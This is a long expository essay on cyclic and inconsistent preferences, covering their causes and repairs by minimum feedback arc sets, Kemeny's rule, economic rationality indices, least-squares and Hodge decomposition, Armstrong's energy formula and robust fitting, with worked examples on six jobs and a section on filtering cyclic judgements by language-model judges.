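Some inconsistency is random error. People misread questions, lose concentration, or guess when two options are close. Suppose someone's real order is A, B, C and they answer each question wrongly with probability *q*, independently of the others. A cycle appears if they get only the A–C question wrong, or if they get only that question right. The total probability is q(1 − q)² + q²(1 − q) = q(1 − q), so an error rate of 10% produces a cycle 9% of the time. Error can explain many cycles, but sometimes only if people err very often. Regenwetter and colleagues describe one study in which error rates of over 25% had to be assumed to avoid concluding that people were intransitive.

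Preferences can look inconsistent because people change their minds between answers. If the adviser answers one question on each of her teaching days, she will say she prefers A to B on Monday, B to C on Wednesday and C to A on Friday, and each answer is correct when she gives it. Chen and colleagues found that supermarket choices vary with the season, the time of day and discounts, so a shopper's preferences may well change between purchases for ordinary reasons.

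**Different criteria for different pairs.** Tversky gives the example of an employer who prefers the more intelligent applicant, but who treats IQ differences of up to three points as meaningless and then decides by experience. Consider three applicants:

| Applicant | IQ | Years of experience |
|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | 6 |
| B | 123 | 4 |
| C | 126 | 2 |

The employer prefers A to B and B to C because of their experience, but C to A because of C's IQ. The employer has applied the rule correctly and has not changed their mind. *Learning Inconsistent Preferences with Gaussian Processes* (Chau, González and Sejdinovic, 2022) describes a similar case, in which some detail about C matters when a person compares it with A, but not with B. The paper's statistical model predicts choices from the features of both options without assuming a utility function, and it outperformed a model that assumes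 one on every real data set tested. This suggests that the inconsistencies in those data were partly predictable. It does not show that individuals used different criteria for different comparisons, because pooling people with different tastes can also produce predictable cycles.

**Pooling several people.** Three people can each be perfectly consistent while their majority vote is not. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara rank three jobs:

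| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | A | B | C |
| Ben | B | C | A |
| Cara | C | A | B |

Ann and Cara prefer A to B, Ann and Ben prefer B to C, and Ben and Cara prefer C to A. Each of these preferences wins by two votes to one, so the majority's preferences form a cycle even though no individual's do. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785. These are the same three orderings as the adviser's, with people in place of days.

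Researchers can create such a cycle without noticing if they analyse only the total votes for each option. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) checks for violations of stochastic transitivity in the pooled choice rates of 31 people who chose between snacks. They had also answered yes or no to snacks one at a time. Among 26 of them, the answers covered all four possible combinations of yes and no, which suggests that the pooled figures combined people with quite different tastes.

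### Why the cause matters

The four causes can leave identical comparison graphs, but they call for different repairs.

| Cause | What happens if the interviewer repeats the questions | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Random error | The answers vary, and the cycle tends to fade as they accumulate | Estimate the preference behind the errors |
| Change of mind | The answers vary with the time or situation | Fit a separate utility function for each situation, or decide which one counts |
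| Different criteria | The same cycle comes back | Ask the person which criterion should decide |
| Pooling | Each person gives consistent answers | Separate the people, then decide how to weigh them against each other |

The wrong repair can lose information. If an analyst treats the adviser's changes of mind as random error and averages her choices, the three meeting places come out equal. The analyst would conclude that she doesn't care where she meets, although she has a clear favourite every day. Treating "the alumni centre on a Monday" and "the alumni centre on a Friday" as different options removes the cycle without discarding any of her answers. The same averaging would make Ann, Ben and Cara look like one indifferent person, when any choice of job will disappoint someone.

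Asking more questions is the right response to random error, which is why statistical models of error depend on having enough answers. But asking the employer more questions will only make the cycle look more certain. The employer has to decide whether small differences in IQ should count, and may be willing to reconsider. When Tversky explained transitivity to his students after the experiment, they were almost certain that their choices had satisfied it, so they may have regarded their cycles as mistakes once they saw them.

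The person comparing six jobs gave each answer only once. Pooling can't explain the cycle, since all the answers came from one person, but any of the other three causes could have produced it. The preference for C over A was weak, which is consistent with an error between two jobs of nearly equal value, or with C's advantages seeming slightly more important that day. Repeating the three questions on another day, and asking why the person prefers C to A, would help distinguish these causes.

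## Discarding the fewest comparisons

An observer who cannot ask the person more questions has to repair the existing data. The simplest repair is to drop comparisons until no cycle remains, then order the options by the remaining comparisons. Graph theorists call a set of arrows that includes at least one from every cycle a feedback arc set ("arc" means arrow). Removing the smallest such set, called a minimum feedback arc set, breaks every cycle while discarding as few of the person's answers as possible.

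The six-job graph has only one cycle, and removing any one of the cycle's three arrows breaks it. The graph therefore has three minimum feedback arc sets, each containing one comparison: A over B, B over C, or C over A.

Turning an arrow into a tie may not be enough to break a cycle. niplav's later essay, *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences*, quotes an example by the researcher Katja Grace. Someone prefers apples to bananas, is indifferent between bananas and oranges, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. They notice the inconsistency and decide that oranges and pears are equally good. The cycle remains, because they still prefer apples to bananas and pears to apples, while bananas, oranges and pears are now tied. Dropping the comparison between oranges and pears would have broken the cycle.

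### Two algorithms that give the same orderings

niplav describes two ways to carry out this repair. The first searches every possible ordering:

1. List all the orderings of the options.
2. For each one, count the arrows to add to or delete from the person's graph to turn it into that ordering.
3. Return every ordering with the smallest count.

The second works on the cycles directly:

1. Find every minimum feedback arc set.
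2. Remove each set in turn from the original graph, which leaves a graph without cycles.
3. List every ordering compatible with each of these graphs. Build each one from the top, as for any graph without cycles, and follow each choice separately where several options could come next.

For the six jobs, both algorithms return the 90 closest orderings. The second finds them by trying each of the three possible deletions, which leave 15, 30 and 45 compatible orderings.

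niplav proves in four lemmas that the two algorithms always agree. The main idea is a short calculation. An ordering of *n* options has n(n − 1)/2 arrows, one for each pair. If the person's graph has *m* arrows and an ordering requires deleting *r* of them, then *m* − *r* arrows survive and the rest of the ordering's arrows are additions. The total number of changes is

r + [n(n − 1)/2 − (m − r)] = n(n − 1)/2 − m + 2r.

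Only *r* depends on the ordering, so the closest orderings are those that delete the fewest arrows. An ordering has no cycles, so the deleted arrows must include at least one from every cycle. A smallest set of arrows that does this is called a minimum feedback arc set. The first algorithm therefore deletes such a set and returns an ordering compatible with the remaining arrows. The second algorithm also finds this ordering. Conversely, every ordering from the second algorithm is a closest ordering, because it deletes exactly the arrows in its minimum feedback arc set. If it kept one of them, a smaller set would have been enough.

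Both algorithms ignore strengths. An analyst can take strengths into account by looking for the feedback arc set with the smallest total strength instead of the fewest arrows. C over A has a strength of 1, B over C has 2 and A over B has 6, so the analyst drops C over A. That leaves the 15 orderings that keep A, B, C and D in that order, and a utility function can now match all four remaining strengths. The gap between these four jobs and the other two is still unknown, because deleting a comparison adds no information about it.

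### The cost of finding the smallest set

Searching every ordering soon becomes impractical. Six jobs have 720 orderings, twelve have 479 million, and twenty have about 2.4 quintillion. niplav proves that finding the closest orderings is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast on every large case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The proof uses Slater's problem, a known NP-hard problem of finding the ordering that reverses the fewest arrows in a graph with one arrow between every pair of options. Each reversal is one deletion and one addition, so a fast way to find niplav's closest orderings would also solve Slater's problem quickly.

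Large cases are often manageable when most pairs have no arrow. The second algorithm relies on the method in *An Exact Method for the Minimum Feedback Arc Set Problem*, by Baharev, Schichl and colleagues. Even in such sparse graphs, the number of cycles can double with each added option, so the method avoids listing them all. It starts with some of the cycles, finds the fewest arrows whose removal breaks them, and checks whether any cycle remains. If one does, the method adds it to the list and searches again.

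Repeatedly dropping the weakest arrow in any cycle until no cycles remain doesn't always discard the least total strength. It does for the six jobs, but Shea-Blymyer and Young's *Inspectable Incrementality in Minimum Feedback Arc Set Solving* gives a graph with three cycles on which it fails. It also fails here if the person adds that D is better than A, with strength 2. There are then two cycles, A–B–C–A and A–B–C–D–A. Dropping C over A, the weakest arrow, breaks only the first, so we must also drop an arrow of strength 2 to break the second, for a total of 3. Dropping only B over C breaks both cycles, for a total of 2.

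### How deletion scores on other criteria

Voting theorists judge voting rules by listing properties a good rule should have, and niplav does the same for repairs. The main rival in that comparison is Hodge decomposition, which keeps every comparison and fits a number to each option. niplav found no clear winner. Deletion fared as follows:

| Criterion | Requirement | Met by deletion? |
|---|---|---|
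| Surjectivity | Every ordering is the repair of some data | Yes |
| Identity | Consistent data stay as they are | Yes |
| Speed | The running time grows only polynomially with the number of options | Not by any known method |
| Uniqueness | Each graph has one repair | No |
| Limited output | The number of returned orderings grows only polynomially | No |
| Preservation of consistent subsets | Every largest consistent part of the data survives in at least one returned ordering | No |
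| Preservation of complete domination | If everything in one group beats everything outside it, the repair agrees | Yes |

A graph with no arrows is the worst case for uniqueness, because every ordering is equally close to it. niplav's later essay revises the average number of closest orderings from 1.9 to 1.5 for graphs of two options, and from about 40 to 18 for six. A graph of two options can have no arrow, one arrow in either direction, or both. These four graphs have 2, 1, 1 and 2 closest orderings, so the average is 1.5, which confirms the later figure. Still, only about 6% of the six-option graphs that niplav sampled had a single closest ordering.

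A repair should preserve preferences within consistent subsets. If someone has consistent preferences among fruits and among dairy products but not among foods in general, the repair should leave their preferences among fruits unchanged. Deletion can fail to do this with only four options. Suppose a person prefers P to Q, Q to both R and S, and both R and S to P, and nobody has asked them to compare R and S. The preference for P over Q belongs to both cycles, so it is the only comparison whose removal breaks both. The algorithm returns the orderings Q, R, S, P and Q, S, R, P. Both reverse the preference for P over Q, even though P and Q form a consistent subset.

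niplav shows that any method that always preserves such subsets must sometimes return an enormous number of orderings. Take *k* separate cycles of three options, and let everything in the first cycle beat everything in the second, and so on down. A largest consistent subset contains one arrow from each cycle, so there are 3ᵏ of them. An ordering can respect at most two of the three arrows in a cycle, so it contains at most 2ᵏ of these subsets. Covering them all takes at least (3/2)ᵏ orderings, which for 60 options in 20 cycles is more than 3,300.

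### Kemeny's voting rule

Voting theorists have studied the same problem for much longer. In 1959 John Kemeny proposed a rule for combining several people's rankings into one. It selects the ranking with the fewest total disagreements, counting one disagreement each time a voter orders a pair differently.

Peters (2026), in *Kemeny Rank Aggregation is NP-Hard for Three Voters*, explains why this amounts to a weighted feedback arc set. Suppose 60 voters prefer A to B and 40 prefer B to A. Every ranking disagrees with at least 40 voters about this pair, and a ranking that puts B above A disagrees with 20 more, so only those 20 can affect which ranking wins. We can therefore draw an arrow from A to B with weight 20, do the same for every other pair, and look for the ranking that contradicts arrows with the smallest total weight. The majority's margin corresponds to strength in the example of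 the six jobs.

Kemeny's rule can also produce ties, as it does for Ann, Ben and Cara, whose majority votes form a cycle. They split two to one on every pair of jobs, so every margin is 1. The rule returns their own three rankings, ABC, BCA and CAB, each with four disagreements in total. When all margins are equal, Kemeny's rankings are exactly the solutions to Slater's problem, as *The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings* (2026) notes.

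Computer scientists had known since 2001 that Kemeny's rule is NP-hard with four voters, but the case of three stayed open for 25 years. Peters proved that it is NP-hard with three as well, using a construction that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra found and that he simplified with the help of AI models. The result also applies to one person with several criteria, such as someone who ranks jobs separately by pay, commute and interest and wants the ranking closest to all three.

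### Measures from economics

Economists use deletion mainly to measure how inconsistent someone is. The Houtman–Maks index is the largest share of choices that are consistent together, which is four out of five for the six jobs. With purchases, a single choice can be evidence that the buyer prefers one basket to many others, and dropping it discards all of those comparisons. The minimum cost index, which Chen and colleagues also calculated, drops individual comparisons instead.

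The Houtman–Maks index has the advantage of needing no unit of measurement. The critical cost efficiency index shrinks budgets towards zero, which makes sense only if people always want more of everything. *Concave Rationalization with an Ideal Point* (2024) deals with people who have a favourite point and dislike moving away from it in any direction. It uses Houtman–Maks because counting choices still works in that setting.

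The choice of index can affect conclusions about how well off people are. *Goodness-of-fit and utility estimation* (2024) used several indices to calculate bounds on households' welfare. Houtman–Maks gave tighter bounds than the efficiency index for 74% of households. Varian's index, which shrinks each budget by its own factor, gave the same bounds as Houtman–Maks for 77% of households, tighter bounds for 20%, and looser bounds for 2%.

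Counting discarded choices treats a slight mistake and a terrible one alike. The swaps index, which Apesteguia and Ballester (2015), in *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare*, introduced, counts how many better options the person passed up in each choice, and looks for the ordering that makes the total as small as possible. Suppose someone picks W over X, X over Y and Y over Z, but picks Z when offered all four. Two orderings contradict only one choice:

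- W, X, Y, Z contradicts the choice of Z from all four, where the person passed up three better options.
- Z, W, X, Y contradicts the choice of Y over Z, where the person passed up one.

The Houtman–Maks index is three out of four with either ordering, while the swaps index selects the second. When every choice is between two options, each mistake passes up exactly one better option, so the two indices agree. The swaps index therefore cannot break the tie among the six jobs.

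Apesteguia and Ballester also showed that, for many models of imperfect decision-making, their index recovers the person's true preferences. Lu and Netzer extended this result to shoppers choosing among unlimited combinations of goods. They found that it holds under a condition that some models of behaviour satisfy and others violate, so whether the closest ordering is the true one depends on the kinds of mistakes people make.

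### Filtering the judgements of language models

AI developers often use one language model to judge which of two others gave the better answer, and they may train smaller judges on the results. These judgements can be cyclic too. In *ELSPR*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Max to compare answers to questions from AlpacaEval, a standard test of how well models follow instructions. They had it compare every pair in both orders and recorded a tie if swapping the order changed the verdict.

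They measured non-transitivity as the share of answers that belong to a group linked by cycles. For Qwen2.5-Max this was 68%, averaged over five sets of questions with seven answers each. This may overstate the inconsistency. If a judge ranks seven answers consistently except that the last beats the first, all seven belong to one cyclic group, although dropping one of the 21 comparisons would remove every cycle.

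Yu and colleagues then filtered the training data. Within each cyclic group, they ranked the answers by number of wins and kept only the judgements that agreed with this ranking. This removed 27,185 of 146,510 judgements, about 19%. The filter can discard more than necessary because it does not look for a minimum feedback arc set. In the paper's example of five answers and ten comparisons, dropping one comparison would break every cycle, but the filter discards three. In a cycle of three answers, each answer has one win, so the filter discards all three comparisons.

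The researchers trained small judges on the original and the filtered data and tested them on answers from models absent from the training data. The average results for judges based on Qwen2.5-7B were:

| | Original data | Filtered data |
|---|---|---|
| Answers in cyclic groups | 64.3% | 50.5% |
| Agreement with human judges | 66.5% | 67.1% |

Removing a random 20% of the data instead left non-transitivity about the same, so the gain in consistency depended on which judgements the filter removed. Judges built on a Llama model improved by a similar amount. Although the filter made the judges much more consistent, their agreement with people rose by only 0.6 points on a test of about 650 questions, and did not rise at all for one of the five judges. Some of the improvement may also be unrelated to cycles, since the filter removes verdicts that changed when the two answers swapped places.

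### Whether fewest deletions is a good principle

The most obvious difficulty is that a repair can return many tied orderings. For these cases, niplav suggests borrowing methods from voting theory or from work on moral uncertainty, which treat each ordering as a vote. The Borda count, for example, scores each option by how many others it ranks above. Across the 90 orderings of the six jobs, C and E tie for first with an average of 3.67, A and B get 2.5 each, and D and F get 1.33. E does as well as C even though the person compared it only with F. A ranks first in only 10 of the 90 orderings, although the person strongly preferred it to B.

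The result also depends on which questions the interviewer asked. With strengths, the original five answers put C third among the first four jobs. If the person adds that D is better than A by 2, the repair that discards the least total strength drops B over C instead of C over A. The order becomes C, D, A, B, so an answer about two other jobs moves C from third to first. In the four-option example, P over Q had to be discarded only because the interviewer had asked about S. Without S, the three remaining comparisons would form one cycle, and two of the three returned orderings would keep P above Q.

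The number of deletions depends on what counts as one comparison. People often state general preferences, such as wanting a short commute over a long one whatever the pay, and each of these implies comparisons between many pairs of jobs. *Eliminating Inconsistencies among CP-Theory Qualitative Preferences* (Rauer, Basu and colleagues, 2026) studies how to repair such statements when several people's preferences conflict. In one example, five statements about two features produce nine arrows. Dropping either of two pairs of statements removes every cycle, so counting statements gives a tie. But dropping one pair removes three arrows and dropping the other removes four, so counting arrows gives a single answer. In the paper's experiments on artificial data, minimising one count often made the other worse, although dropping the fewest statements was a reasonable compromise. An ordinary minimum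 feedback arc set would not help, because the arrows it leaves may not follow from any subset of the statements.

The most serious problem is that the discarded comparison may be the one the person thought about most. Someone might have spent a month deciding between P and Q and a few seconds on each of the other four comparisons, and deletion would still reverse the careful judgement. Weighting comparisons by strength does not solve this, because strength measures how much better one option is, not how sure the person is. The person comparing six jobs may have decided after long thought that C is slightly better than A, but rated A over B a 6 on first impression.

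An interviewer could also ask how confident the person is in each comparison and use that confidence as the weight. Suppose the person is 60% sure of A over B, 90% sure of B over C and 95% sure of C over A. The repair that discards the least weight now drops A over B, the comparison with the largest stated gap, and B ranks above A, C and D.

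## Keeping every comparison and fitting the closest utility function

Deletion repairs a cycle by removing one answer and leaving the others unchanged. Another approach keeps every answer and treats each as partly right. It looks for the utility function whose gaps are as close as possible to the gaps the person stated, even if few of them match exactly. Different definitions of "close" give different orders for the six jobs.

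### Least squares

The most common definition adds up squared errors. For each comparison, we subtract the fitted gap from the stated gap, square the result, and choose the utilities that make the total as small as possible. For the six jobs the total is

(6 − [u(A) − u(B)])² + (2 − [u(B) − u(C)])² + (1 − [u(C) − u(A)])² + (2 − [u(C) − u(D)])² + (1 − [u(E) − u(F)])².

At the minimum, moving a single job up or down cannot improve the fit, so the errors on that job's comparisons balance. Raising B narrows the gap between A and B and widens the gap between B and C. The errors on those two comparisons must be equal, or a small move would reduce the total error. The same argument shows that A's two errors are equal, so all three errors in the cycle are the same size. D, E and F each appear in only one comparison, so the fit can match those comparisons exactly.

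The fitted gaps around the cycle must add up to zero, but the stated gaps add up to 9. The three equal errors make up the difference, so each is 3.

| Comparison | Stated gap | Fitted gap | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| B over C | 2 | −1 | 3 |
| C over A | 1 | −2 | 3 |
| C over D | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| E over F | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Setting u(B) to 0 gives A = 3, C = 1 and D = −1. E is 1 above F, but their position relative to the other four jobs is still unknown.

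The least-squares order, A, C, B, D, contradicts two of the person's answers, B over C and C over A. Deletion by strength returns A, B, C, D, which contradicts only C over A. The least-squares utilities are still much closer by squared error, with a total of 27. The utilities from deletion miss C over A by 9 and match every other comparison, for a total of 81. Squaring gives one large error more weight than several moderate ones, so least squares spreads a contradiction around the cycle instead of putting it all on one comparison.

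With a single cycle, the fit subtracts the cycle's average strength from every comparison, so it reverses every comparison that is weaker than average. Here the average is 3, so the comparisons with strengths of 2 and 1 are both reversed. B over C would have kept its direction only if the person had given it a strength above 3.5, the average of the other two.

If the person doesn't say how strong each preference is, we can set every strength to 1. The average in the cycle is then 1, so A, B and C tie, with D one unit below C. This gives a single answer, whereas deletion returned 90 orderings. But as with the adviser's averaged choices, the tie does not mean that the person is indifferent among A, B and C.

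When a person has compared every pair, the fitted utility of an option is the average of its stated gaps with all the options, including a gap of zero with itself. Jiang and colleagues point out that this is the Borda count up to a change of scale, so least squares extends Borda's method to data with missing comparisons. Treating an unanswered question as a tie would distort the fit. Suppose there are six options and the person says only that A is better than B by 1. The fitted gap between A and B is then 1. If the other 14 pairs were recorded as ties, A's average would be 1/6 and B's −1/6, and the gap would shrink to 1/3.

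Least squares also takes little computation. It requires solving one linear equation per option, which takes a number of steps proportional to at most the cube of the number of options, whereas finding the fewest deletions is NP-hard. The two approaches can disagree widely. Jiang and colleagues cite a 2000 theorem by Saari and Merlin about complete rankings by a group of voters. The Borda count always ranks Kemeny's winner above Kemeny's loser, and Kemeny's rule always ranks Borda's winner above Borda's loser, but the two orderings can otherwise differ in any way.

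### What the leftover part diagnoses

The leftover 3s in the table form a pattern of their own. They run from A to B to C and back to A, with as much flowing into each job as out of it. Jiang and colleagues use a branch of mathematics called Hodge theory to show that any set of stated gaps splits in exactly one way into three parts that add up to the original:

- The consistent part contains the gaps of the fitted utility function. In the six-job data these are 3, −1, −2, 2 and 1.
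- The triangular part, or curl, circulates around loops of three options.
- The harmonic part circulates only around longer loops. Within every loop of three, it adds up to zero.

The three parts are at right angles to one another, so their squared sizes add up to the squared size of the original answers. The squared strengths of the person's five answers total 46, of which the consistent part accounts for 19 and the circulation for 27. By this measure, more than half of what the person said fits no utility function. Jiang and colleagues call the size of the leftover a "certificate of reliability" for the ranking. The ranking summarises the data well if the leftover is small, but if it is large, they see no reason to treat the ranking as more informative than the cycles.

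All of the circulation in the six-job data is triangular, because the only loop has three options. Suppose instead that someone prefers job W to X, X to Y, Y to Z and Z to W, each by 1, and has never compared W with Y or X with Z. The fit gives all four jobs the same utility, so all of the data is left over. This remainder is purely harmonic because the comparisons contain no loop of three.

Now suppose the interviewer asks about W and Y, and the person calls them equal. The four jobs still tie, but the ring is now two triangles, W–X–Y and W–Y–Z, each of which adds up to 2. All of the leftover now counts as triangular, although the person has not changed any earlier answer. So the split between the two kinds of circulation depends partly on which questions the interviewer asked. A large harmonic part is a sign that comparisons across the loop are missing, and asking for them shows where the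 conflict lies.

Data with every pair compared never have a harmonic part. According to *Robust Statistical Ranking* (Xu, Xiong and colleagues, 2014), when an interviewer picks pairs at random, the number of pairs that is enough to link *n* options into one class grows like *n* log *n*. The number that is enough to also rule out a harmonic part grows like *n*^1.5. For 100 options, ignoring constant factors, these are about 460 and 1,000 of the 4,950 possible pairs.

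Jiang and colleagues suggest, as a rough guide, that if the triangular part is large and the harmonic part is small, the ranking is probably sound on a coarse scale but unreliable between options ranked close together. For example, many food lovers might disagree on how to order hamburgers, hot dogs and pizza, or caviar, foie gras and truffles, while nearly all put the second group above the first. This guide can mislead, because three options in a loop need not be close in rank. The loop among the six jobs includes the jobs that the fit ranks first and third out of four.

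For a finer test, we take one pair at a time and divide the average circulation around its triangle by the pair's fitted gap. Jiang and colleagues call this ratio the relative curl, and when it is above 1, the circulation is larger than the gap. For the six jobs, the average circulation is 3, so the ratio is 1 for A and B, 1.5 for A and C, and 3 for B and C. The fitted order is therefore least reliable for B and C, the pair that least squares and deletion order differently.

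### Six films on Netflix

Jiang and colleagues tried the method on ratings that Netflix released for a prediction competition. The data covered about 17,000 films and 480,000 customers over 74 months. Only 25 films received ratings in every month, and from these the researchers chose six whose average scores drifted noticeably up or down. Averaging over all the years would mix ratings from periods when viewers scored the same film differently, so the researchers compared two films only through customers who had rated both in the same month.

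They built the pairwise data in several ways, including from the average difference in stars and from the share of customers who preferred each film, ignoring by how much. Using the shares left the smallest proportion of the data unexplained. They also compared the results with scores from MRQE, a directory of film reviews. *Shakespeare in Love* came first or second by every method, and *The Waterboy* came last by all except the review scores, where it came fourth.

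*Witness* and *October Sky* each ranked first, second or third depending on the method. Relative curl exceeded 1 in only two triangles, with ratios of 3.6 and 4.1, and both triangles contained this pair, so the researchers concluded that the order of these two films was unreliable.

These ratios are so large because the two films were close to a tie. The fitted gap between them was only 0.004, both on the star differences and on the shares of customers, while the gap between the first film and the last was 0.39 on the second scale. Even a very small circulation can outweigh a gap of 0.004. The test still gives the right advice about the order of the two films, but a high ratio can mean either that people contradicted themselves strongly or that they hardly distinguished the two options.

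### Armstrong's energy formula

Stuart Armstrong reached a similar method by starting instead from partial preferences, which are judgements within a person's mental model that compare situations differing in only one respect. At first, he turned each partial preference into its own small utility function and added these together. In the simplest case, the function assigns +½ to the preferred option, −½ to the other and 0 to everything else.

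In a 2019 post, *Toy model piece #5*, he explains why he gave this up. His example, which is unrelated to the six jobs, has five preferences, all of strength 1: A over B, B over C, A over C, B over D and B over E.

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding the small utility functions | 1 | 1 | −1 | −½ | −½ |
| Armstrong's later method | ⅔ | 0 | −⅔ | −1 | −1 |

Addition makes A and B equal, although the only direct comparison between them favours A. B gains half a point each time the person prefers it to something, so adding one more easy comparison, such as B over F, would put B above A. An interviewer could fix this by also asking the person to compare A with D and E. But Armstrong replies that the person may have no separate opinion about A and D, and may infer one from preferring A to B and B to D.

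He also objects to how addition sets the gap between A and C. Given only A over B and B over C, addition puts A above C by 1. Adding the preference for A over C raises the gap to 2, even though the first two preferences already implied that A is better than C. If the gap had started out larger than 1, a direct statement that A is better than C by only 1 should have narrowed it.

The same fault appears in the six-job data. Addition gives A 2.5, C 0.5, D −1 and B −2, where each total is half the sum of that job's stated gaps. B comes below D, although the person said that B is better than C and C is better than D, because B's loss to A counts in full, with no allowance for A being a strong competitor. Least squares starts from the same sums, then adjusts them for which jobs each job was compared with. When a person has compared every pair, this adjustment doesn't change the order, so the two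 methods give the same order.

Armstrong's replacement treats each preference as pulling two options towards a certain distance apart. He calls the mismatch "energy", as if each comparison were a stretched spring. If a preference *i* has strength wᵢ and ranks H above G, and Ûᵢ is its own small utility function, the mismatch for that pair is

(wᵢ[Ûᵢ(H) − Ûᵢ(G)] − [U(H) − U(G)])².

A partial preference may rank many pairs, so he takes the average over all of them. He then multiplies each preference's average by wᵢ, adds up the results, and chooses the U that makes the total smallest. For a preference between two options, Ûᵢ(H) − Ûᵢ(G) is 1 and there is only one pair, so its contribution is

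wᵢ (wᵢ − [U(H) − U(G)])².

This is weighted least squares on the comparison graph, where each comparison's strength is both the target utility gap and the weight on the squared error.

All the strengths in the five-preference example are 1, so the weights make no difference. The stated gaps around the loop from A to B to C and back to A add up to 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 instead of 0, as a consistent utility function requires. The fit splits this discrepancy into three errors of ⅓, which puts A ⅔ above B, B ⅔ above C, and A 4/3 above C. The gap of 4/3 is between the 1 that the person stated directly and the 2 implied by their preferences for A over B and B over C. D and E are each 1 below B because no other preference constrains them.

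In the six-job data, the weights do matter. The balancing argument now applies to each error multiplied by its weight, so the three errors in the cycle are in proportion to 1/6, 1/2 and 1. Because they still add up to 9, they are 0.9, 2.7 and 5.4.

| Pair | Stated gap | Equal weights | Armstrong's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A − B | 6 | 3 | 5.1 |
| B − C | 2 | −1 | −0.7 |
| A − C | −1 | 2 | 4.4 |

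The strongest comparison now barely changes and the weakest changes most, but the order is still A, C, B, D. With equal weights, a comparison in a cycle of three keeps its direction if it is stronger than the arithmetic mean of the other two. With Armstrong's weights, it must be stronger than their geometric mean. The person gave B over C a strength of 2, and the geometric mean of the other two strengths, 6 and 1, is about 2.45, so B still ranks below C.

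Armstrong uses strength twice because people who say they slightly prefer one thing to another usually mean both that the gap is small and that they don't much mind if the order is reversed. He accepts that other kinds of agent could have one without the other, but thinks the two generally go together in humans.

Like any fit to the stated gaps, the formula does not place E and F relative to the other four jobs. Armstrong places them by giving every linked class the same average utility, a rule that addresses missing data rather than contradictions. The formula is one step in his procedure for building a utility function from partial preferences and judgements about how to combine them.

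### Preferences as a field of arrows

So far, the options have been a short list. In 2020, Michael Aird and Justin Shovelain proposed treating preferences as continuous instead. They describe a situation by its position on scales such as wealth and security. At every position, an arrow shows which way the person would like to move, and its length shows how strongly. Together, the arrows form a vector field. niplav notes in *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences* that this approach closely resembles Hodge decomposition.

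If the arrows come from a utility function, they all point uphill on it. Some fields have no such function. If the arrows showed flowing water, a stick dropped in at a point where the field has curl would spin. Someone following the arrows around a small loop there could gain at every step and still return to where they started. Curl is the continuous version of the circulation around a triangle.

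As an example, let *x* and *y* be a car's weight and sportiness, measured from a buyer's ideal car. Suppose that at each point the buyer's arrow is (−x − y, x − y). It splits into two:

- (−x, −y) points straight at the ideal car. It is the uphill direction of the utility function U = −(x² + y²)/2.
- (−y, x) points around the ideal car in a circle and has a curl of 2 everywhere.

Aird and Shovelain suggest using the Helmholtz theorem, the physicists' version of this split, to discard the circulating part. The buyer's remaining preferences then fit a utility function that is highest at the ideal car. They had not tried this on real data, and a person's answers never supply a full field. Comparing four cars gives only about four arrows, and many smooth fields match those arrows but differ elsewhere. The split also depends on the boundary of the region. In the example, discarding the circulating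 part gives the least-squares fit on a disc centred on the ideal car. On a square, the circulating arrows cross the edges, so the closest utility function is different.

Even after curl is removed, a utility function may not fit what remains. The field (−y, x)/(x² + y²), defined everywhere except the centre, has no curl, yet someone who follows it around the centre gains at every step and returns to the start, so no utility function fits it. Curl only measures cycles in very small loops, and this cycle appears only in loops that go around the hole at the centre. A buyer's space of cars could have such a hole if nobody makes or can imagine a car of medium weight and medium sportiness. This kind of cycle is the harmonic part again, and the ring of four jobs with no comparison across it is the simplest example.

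### When strong claims overturn weak ones

Least squares depends on the person using the same unit for every comparison, even within one linked class. Suppose the person gave B over C and C over A in a different survey, where each point was worth three points in the survey that covered A over B. In the first survey's units, the strengths are 6, 6 and 3 instead of 6, 2 and 1. Their average is 5, so the fitted order becomes A, B, C, which no longer reverses B over C. If each point was worth two, the strengths are 6, 4 and 2, and B and C tie. Deletion without strengths gives the same result in all three cases, since changing the units does not change which option the person preferred in each comparison.

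Preference strengths can also cause the method to reverse a stated preference when there is no cycle. Suppose someone prefers W to X by 1, X to Y by 10, and W to Y by 1. The order W, X, Y satisfies all three comparisons. Least squares gives X a utility of 3, W about 0.67 and Y about −3.67, so it ranks X first even though the person said they prefer W to X. The large gap between X and Y raises X's utility, and W's small lead over Y keeps W's low. niplav says the method leaves consistent data unchanged. That is true for a full set of comparisons with equal strengths, but in general the strengths must be consistent too, and people's numbers rarely are.

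This makes the result easy to influence. Someone who understood the method and wanted B above C could report a strength of 4 instead of 2. niplav gives a similar example in which one of three voters misreports their scores and changes the group's fitted order in their own favour.

A single wild answer can have the same effect by accident. Suppose the person also says that A is better than D by 10 and that B is better than D by 4. The person has now compared all six pairs among the first four jobs, and every answer except C over A fits A = 10, B = 4, C = 2 and D = 0 exactly. Least squares takes the average for each job and gives A 3.75, C 0.25, B 0 and D −4. C still ranks above B because that one answer raised C's score by 2.25.

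Minimizing the sum of the absolute errors, instead of their squares, avoids this. The best fit then matches the five agreeing answers and puts the whole error of 9 on C over A. Xu and colleagues use a compromise from the statistician Peter Huber, whose penalty grows with the square of the error up to a chosen limit and linearly beyond it. With a limit of 1, the same data give A 5.5, B 0, C −1.5 and D −4, which restores the order A, B, C, D. Xu and colleagues developed the method for ratings by online workers, who may answer carelessly when bored, and proved that it can identify the bad answers when their errors are large enough and the pairs are random.

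Minimizing absolute errors helps only when several loops overlap. The original five answers have one loop, and any way of dividing the 9 between its three comparisons gives the same total error, so the rule allows the fit that drops C over A, the fit that drops A over B, and every fit in between. Weighting each absolute error by strength gives a single fit. It puts the whole error on the weakest comparison, C over A, which gives the same result as deletion by strength.

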